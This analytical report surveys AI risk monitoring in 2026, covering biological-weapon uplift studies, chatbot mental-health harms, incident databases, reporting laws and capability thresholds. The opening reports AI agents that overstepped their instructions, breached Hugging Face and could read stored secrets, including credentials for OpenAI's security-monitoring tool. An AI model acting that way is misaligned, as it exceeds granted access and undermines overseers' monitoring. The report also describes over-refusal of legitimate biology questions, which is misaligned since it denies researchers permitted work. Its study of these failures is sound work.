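OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Before the attack, this monitoring had covered many training runs and most internal programming work, but not the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

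OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time under a 30-minute rule. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods based on this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of misbehaviour. Frequent false alarms would also make the 30-minute rule hard to keep up. The monitors need protection from the agents too, which could read 956 stored secrets during the incident, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

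The wider monitoring didn't make OpenAI quicker to tell the people affected. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days when it published its new incident-handling rules on 26 August, and it waited another 15 days before informing the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and promised immediate notification in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

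That review covers tests going back to November 2025, so it may uncover more old breaches. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would then show a surge in late 2026, even if the agents had overstepped their instructions more often in the spring.

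## Help with biological weapons

Waiting for incidents is harder to defend for biological weapons than for any other AI threat, because a biological attack could kill a very large number of people the first time it succeeds. After most cyberattacks, people can repair the damage and improve their defences before the next one. No known biological attack has involved AI. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

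### The argument for acting before an incident

The argument has five premises:

1. A biological attack could be catastrophic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to the Americas.
2. Attacks have been rare partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill and resources.
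3. AI could supply some of the missing skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that it will give the abilities of an expert to malicious but otherwise average people.
4. Smaller incidents may not come first, so counting them can't be relied on for a warning.
5. Safeguards take time to build. METR (2026) estimates that the filters AI companies use to block dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

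If all five premises are true, a developer who waits for proof will act too late. The fourth is less certain than it looks, because would-be attackers might fail several times first and the police might notice, though nobody can rely on that.

The third premise is the most disputed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that an attacker must complete many difficult steps in a row, and that AI helps substantially with only the early ones. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.8%. If AI raised three of those chances to 90%, the overall chance would be only 4.6%. Olvera is right that most attempts would fail, but if the same number of people tried, the expected number of successes would be nearly six times as high.

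Precautions have downsides too, including slower medical research. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and that a safeguard would stop half of such attacks. The safeguard would save 50 lives a year on average. If it also slowed research enough to cause 100 deaths a year, it would do more harm than good. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, it would save 500 lives a year and clearly be worthwhile. Forecasters can't tell from experience which figure is right, since ten years without an attack would be at least 99% likely either way.

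A correct warning about a rare disaster will nearly always look like a false alarm, because the disaster usually doesn't happen. If companies keep announcing that they can't rule out a danger and nothing happens, governments and customers may stop listening.

Safeguards against biological weapons have already hindered some research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. If the company was right that the requests it now allows are harmless, at least that share of the earlier blocks were false alarms. Anthropic still bars virology and toxicology requests.

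A refusal may also protect nobody if another model gives the answer. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports how six models responded to a legitimate question about processing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert rated two of the open-weight models' answers above Opus 5's. This was only one question with one grader, but it shows how a filter can inconvenience a researcher without keeping the information from anybody.

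### Scores on biology tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its questions ask how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, a skill that people mostly learn through practice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, gives these scores:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Leading experts, each on part of the test | 22% |
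| Novices with AI | 28% |
| The latest models alone | 55% to 61% |

OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology questions, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were failing to get the best answers out of them.

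Newer tests cover more specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The report cautions that the Virology Capabilities Test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. It used only the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out 172 of the 279 questions, so its result isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

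In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can operate specialised biology software, which normally takes expertise. Many of the seven models scored around 80% on questions about which tool suits a given function. The models did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most couldn't run the tools with perfect consistency.

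These results support a forecast that models will know more biology next year, but not a forecast of how many more people could make a weapon. A high score on a biology benchmark doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. METR points out that these benchmarks were most useful while models still did worse than experts, because a low score helped to rule out danger.

### The safeguard decisions of 2025 and 2026

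AI companies acted on this evidence before anyone had settled what it meant. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could. In July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Hindustan Times reports that Google also tightened its precautions that year.

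In 2026, Anthropic assessed help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. It wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated that threshold in August, so the June judgement is harder to compare with later ones.

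By September, Anthropic was saying that two of its older models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had not been able to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. If so, the safeguards of May 2025 came about a year before Anthropic had a model that could help such users. This doesn't settle whether the original alarm was false, because that alarm was about people with only basic training. The best evidence on whether models help them is a laboratory trial.

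### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that represented the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

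Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted how many people would complete the core sequence:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast of what people could do with AI models was far too high, whereas most forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 were too low.

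The trial provides much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes only that a large effect is unlikely.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with AI having no effect or making success less likely, but they put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 85.5%. People with AI also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and those who grew cells needed fewer attempts to do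 so.

Zhang and colleagues' figure for on-screen questions was 4.16 times, and the lower end of their interval (2.63) is just above the upper end of the laboratory study's interval (2.62). The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks, but both measured what AI adds for novices who already have the internet. AI helped much more with on-screen questions than with laboratory work. A forecaster who treated test scores as a direct measure of danger would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

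### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people can't learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more didn't do better, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work for advice.

Bad advice was also a large part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and RAND researchers reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before starting the physical work in one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people with AI had requested the right materials. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

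That puts the success rate for the hands-on part at up to 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed correct advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The actual number would probably be lower, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at the physical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial therefore can't show that current models are equally unhelpful, nor can it show what people could do after proper training, because participants had only four hours of instruction in using AI. Experts or well-funded teams might benefit more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Laboratory work with AI may also come to require less human skill.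 GPT-5 has run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*.

Other limits make the results look more worrying than they should. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Even the few people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could carry out a whole project by themselves, let alone make a weapon.

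By November 2026, no comparable trial of that year's models had appeared. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during it. METR, which helped to run it, proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

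### What monitoring can see

AI developers can detect a person asking for help with biological weapons long before any attack. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned their accounts, but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

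*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May in which automated filters flagged a request for help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily. The filters caught it with almost no delay because they reacted to the request itself. Another case didn't set off an alarm at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*.

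It is very hard to calculate the precision of such alarms, meaning the share that are real threats, because the same biological research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Investigators of a cyberattack, by contrast, can usually establish whether someone broke in. Even after an investigation, Anthropic could not say how many of its five cases were real threats.

Developers' monitoring also has gaps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. These exchanges didn't involve the general public, but the case shows that a failure can last for months. As with cyberattacks, developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

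Companies that make synthetic DNA can act at a later stage. Before making the DNA, they compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, they investigate the customer and can stop the order. But screening has been largely an "honor system", as DNA company executive Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He adds that database checks become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike those found in nature.

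In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio says that by 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

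On 5 November 2026, the United States introduced stricter rules for buying synthetic DNA. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to use approved suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious orders to the authorities. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall says in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that the rules also leave out DNA-making machines already in use and other ways of altering pathogens.

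In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In a passage that US senator Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House, they warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". The passage gave no date or probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

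Wastewater sequencing can detect an outbreak only after people are infected. Laboratories read genetic material from sewage and look for known pathogens or unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Coverage depends on where they take samples, and the delay depends on how fast the disease spreads, how much they sequence and how quickly they process the samples. Suppose a programme can detect a virus once 1,000 people in a city are infected. If infections start with one person and double every four days, they will reach 1,000 in about 40 days. If the laboratory needs another week, they will reach about 3,400 before it raises the alarm.

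| Method | What it covers | Earliest alarm | Can it warn before an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse detection by AI developers | Models that companies run themselves, with filters on | When someone asks for help | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Orders from companies that screen | Before the company makes the DNA | Yes, if the attacker orders DNA |
| Wastewater sequencing | Places where laboratories take samples | Weeks after the first infection, in the example | No, but it can speed up the response |

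Developers can change their filters quickly once they have built them, but national DNA screening rules take much longer to change. The White House ordered a revision of its 2024 screening framework in May 2025, the same month Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards. The new rules came 18 months later and won't be fully in force until October 2027, 16 months after Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

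## Harms found by counting incidents

Unlike a biological attack, many AI harms affect one person or family at a time, and outsiders learn of them from news stories, complaints and lawsuits. Trends in test scores did not show how many chatbot users would have a mental-health crisis, or how many AI-generated images of child abuse would appear online. People found both problems by noticing single cases and then counting them.

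### Mental-health crises among chatbot users

In early 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot about climate change. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Later reports fit his warning, but he gave no date or probability. Capability benchmarks couldn't have provided either, because a model that gets better at mathematics may get better or worse at talking to somebody in distress.

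In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. By mid-2025, newspapers were describing ChatGPT users who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* recounts that in August 2025 the family of an American high school student sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November. The claims in a lawsuit are only allegations, but the case can reveal conversations that only the user and the company could otherwise have read.

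Individual cases can't show how common a problem is. OpenAI estimated this from its own records and published the results in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below come from applying OpenAI's percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* does.

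| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a lot. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people. The system also misses people who never mention their symptoms.

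Even a perfect count of these users wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people in any large population are having a crisis, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To find out whether the chatbot made things worse, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who don't use one, or with themselves before they started. OpenAI also gave no figures for earlier months, so its estimate can't show whether the problem was growing.

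OpenAI reported progress in the same announcement. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians and retrained the model, and it estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. The results varied with the method:

- In real conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction compared with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August.
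- On a set of difficult test conversations, an automated grader passed 92% of the new model's answers, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.
- Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers about these symptoms.

The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI chose both the standards and the test conversations. The direction of the change is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain. A lower rate of bad answers also might not mean fewer of them. If the rate fell by 65% but the number of such conversations tripled, the number of bad answers would rise by 5%.

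OpenAI seems to have responded quickly. The new model dates from 3 October, seven weeks after the version it replaced, although the work with clinicians had begun earlier. More of the delay came before the response. OpenAI already tested its models for answers about suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025, more than two years after the Belgian case. It could have searched its records for these signs much sooner, without a forecast.

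### How the databases collect cases

When a company doesn't publish such estimates, outsiders have to rely on public reports. Two collections cover AI incidents of all kinds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions and methods.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors also search for cases. It accepts alleged harms and near misses, and groups all reports of one event as a single incident. In October 2025, it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the other collection, the AI Incidents Monitor. It searches reputable news media for events in which AI led to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of human rights.

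The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's count reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 a month. At that average rate, the OECD's monitor records as many incidents in five or six weeks as the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025, even though the OECD's definition leaves out near misses. The difference must come largely from how the two collect and group cases.

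Neither total is final, because the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for past years, as Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Incidents can be added long after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Eleven concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and at least eight of those happened before 2026. One is a killing in Maine in February 2025 by a man whose delusions reportedly involved ChatGPT. The database added it more than 14 months later, long after OpenAI had changed its model.

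The same batch shows how much the editors' choices affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there, then worked backwards through the local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search found cases that the international press had missed, and other small countries may have just as many that nobody has looked for.

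### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that people report

Suppose that a chatbot becomes more popular and safer in the same year, while press coverage makes its users more likely to report problems:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 160 million |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 5 |
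| Total harms | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share reported | 10% | 25% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Incident reports can double even when the risk to each user has halved and fewer people have come to harm. If journalists lose interest, reports may also fall while the harm gets worse.

The databases can also attract press attention that distorts their counts. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, a Guardian headline described such fraud as industrial in scale and credited the finding to a study. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), one of whom helps run the database, cite this episode in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* as a reason to be more careful with such declarations.

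### Counts of AI-generated abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its analysts first came across AI-generated examples in spring 2023. The IWF can decide whether an image is illegal much more easily than OpenAI can diagnose a user from a conversation, but its figures still lead to very different conclusions depending on what one counts:

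| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images only | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | down by about a third |

The reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the combined growth from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the videos from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The 2024 figures for images follow from these by subtraction. Someone tracking only still images would have concluded in 2025 that the problem was shrinking, while offenders were turning to video.

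The IWF then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). A British service that helps children remove intimate images of themselves also received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The rise in children's reports makes it less likely that the IWF found more images only because its analysts searched harder, though children may also have become more aware of the service.

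The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) probably undercounts AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and its count may become less reliable as image generators improve. IWF analysts say they often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real child it depicts.

American figures on child abuse material show how badly a count can mislead. Online companies report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) on a form with a "Generative AI" checkbox. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and the press described a flood of AI-made images. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which later told Bloomberg that none of them involved AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking its AI training data against a list of known abuse images, and had set the check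 so broadly that many matches were false.

This misunderstanding lasted about six months. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that it reached the press release for a Senate bill. She blames the form as well as Amazon, because companies ticked the same box for several very different things. NCMEC now separates Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the rest of its 2025 total of 1.5 million. Just over 7,000 of the remaining reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. That is about 0.5% of the total, but still a serious problem.

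### Six phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies face similar difficulties during an epidemic. Many infected people never take a test, results arrive late, and more people seek tests when the disease is in the news. Agencies therefore often describe an outbreak by its phase rather than wait for an exact infection rate. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident:

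| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very rare for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high rate, and controls have made little difference |
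| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

The first two phases may need only routine monitoring, while rapid expansion or an endemic, unmitigated harm calls for immediate investigation. A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

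Most of these definitions depend on a rate, which requires knowing how much people use the system. Abraham and colleagues try to compensate for missing usage data by correcting the counts for late reporting, dividing them by a substitute measure of use, and adjusting for press attention using Google search data. They then use statistical methods to look for lasting changes in the adjusted series.

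The researchers tested the approach on self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The AI Incident Database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month, the database and the official record agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. The automatic method clearly failed, although part of the mismatch arises because the database also included cars that a human driver supervised and incidents outside California.

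The number of incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflected growing use rather than growing danger. But the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. From the database's reports, they identified when the company Cruise entered and left the Californian market, which matched two of the important changes in the official record. This is weak support for the method, because they had already analysed the official data. The changes they identified were also in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was.

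Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed high for the next 43 months. Their six-phase rules classified the problem as mitigated, but they overrode that result and called it endemic and unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced deepfakes.

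The result held up under different model settings, but that doesn't show that the method would have given an extra year of warning. The jump was found in retrospect, using data up to September 2025, and nobody has shown that the method would have detected it in 2022. The paper also links the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, which didn't appear until 2023.

Comparing the 2018 Uber crash with the spread of deepfake software is useful for planning a response. After Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian, the company suspended its tests at once, and regulators knew whom to call. No regulator could recall the deepfake software, because anonymous users had copied it thousands of times. A warning of the same quality would have allowed quick action on the cars but very little on deepfakes.

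### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting should produce better data than press coverage, but the new AI laws cover only some kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European and Californian definitions and deadlines, and note that New York has adopted California's definition.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | With the rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
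| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The California date comes from ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*. The European date reflects a delay that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate EU duties for general-purpose models, which began in 2025, require developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

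None of these laws was written to protect chatbot users' mental health. California's SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so a single suicide after months of conversation would not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, even one that AI caused indirectly. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which generally don't include ordinary chatbots, so a report would probably have to come under the duties for general-purpose models. The European rules also leave out most near misses. California's clause on deception covers some of them. It could apply to an agent that misleads its developer, but only if the deception clearly increases a catastrophic risk.

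The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymized yearly summary starting in 2027. New York's new oversight office will also publish yearly reports. The EU requires companies to inform the authorities but doesn't generally require the authorities to publish what they learn. None of the three laws requires companies to report how much people use their systems, which is the requirement that made California's self-driving data so useful.

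Another Californian law, SB 243, addresses the mental-health problem more directly. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. Without the number of users, however, a rise in referrals could mean more people in crisis, more users or a chatbot that has become better at recognising distress.

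### When the sign stops matching the threat

A monitor can also fail when its data are plentiful and arrive on time. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated US flu levels from people's searches. Google had compared 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. Search data were available within about a day, while the official figures took a week or two.

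Google Flu Trends' estimates matched the official figures well at first, but around the peak of the 2012–13 season they were roughly twice as high. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

People's reasons for searching had probably changed. Suppose 1,000 searches a day had usually meant 100 people with flu. If news about a bad flu season then leads healthy people to make another 1,000 searches a day, the system will report 200 cases when there are still only 100. Lazer and colleagues also suspected changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related health terms to users. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

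The same drift could affect a company's count of users in distress. If people learn that mentioning suicidal thoughts makes ChatGPT recommend a helpline, some who don't want that response may stop mentioning them. The measured share would fall without anyone being safer. Abraham and colleagues' adjustment for press attention has a similar weakness, because it relies on search data too.

Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's flu estimates with official figures that were a few weeks old worked better than using Google's estimates alone, because the official figures regularly corrected Google's errors. Hospitals could provide a similar check on chatbot companies by recording whether patients admitted with psychosis had used a chatbot heavily, and comparing them with other patients.

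## Capability thresholds, which combine forecasts and monitoring

AI developers combine forecasts with monitoring in their safety policies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), such a policy usually sets levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, lists the safeguards planned for each level, commits the developer to testing, and includes emergency plans. The developer tests models repeatedly to see how close they are to a threshold, and needs a forecast to decide how close is too close.

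### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. The developer finds out at the next test and only then starts work on the safeguards, while ability keeps growing. If it doubles at a steady pace, the safeguards will be ready in time when

alarm level = threshold ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) / doubling time)

Suppose a developer tests every 3 months, needs 6 months to build its safeguards, and has set the threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours:

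| Doubling time | Safety margin | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 16.4 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 7.1 hours |

METR's original estimate of the doubling time for time horizons was 7 months, and the latest is 3.6 months. A developer who still relied on the original estimate would set the alarm at 16.4 hours. If the true doubling time were 4 months, models would go from 16.4 to 40 hours in 5.1 months. Up to three of those months could pass before the next test, leaving as little as 2.1 months for work that takes six.

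The opposite mistake is expensive but safer. If the developer assumed 3.6 months and the true figure was 7 months, the safeguards would be ready at least eight months before anyone needed them.

Measurement error can also use up the margin. The upper limit of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, so a model that seems just below the alarm level could already be past the threshold.

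The formula also assumes smooth growth. Suppose the doubling time is 4 months and a test finds a model just below the alarm level. Right after the test, the developer builds a model four times as capable. Capability would then reach the threshold in a month, but the next test is three months away. To allow for a fourfold jump, the developer would have to multiply the margin by four, to 19, and set the alarm at 2.1 hours.

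Scores can jump past an alarm threshold between tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's best score on capture-the-flag exercises, a form of hacking contest, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. If the alarm had been set at 50%, a test every three months would have found the models well below it and then well above it. OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach the "High" level of its safety policy. This avoids the need for an alarm but commits the company to safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

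Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to the formula. The company says it may test more often or move its alert threshold if progress is too fast for its "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that the policy does not define this buffer. It also criticises the promise to test again after a meaningful gain in ability, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large to prepare for. Testing at fixed, short intervals would avoid this problem.

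### Tests that miss the crossing

The tests discussed so far are assumed to always detect when a model has passed the alarm level. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can fail to detect this.

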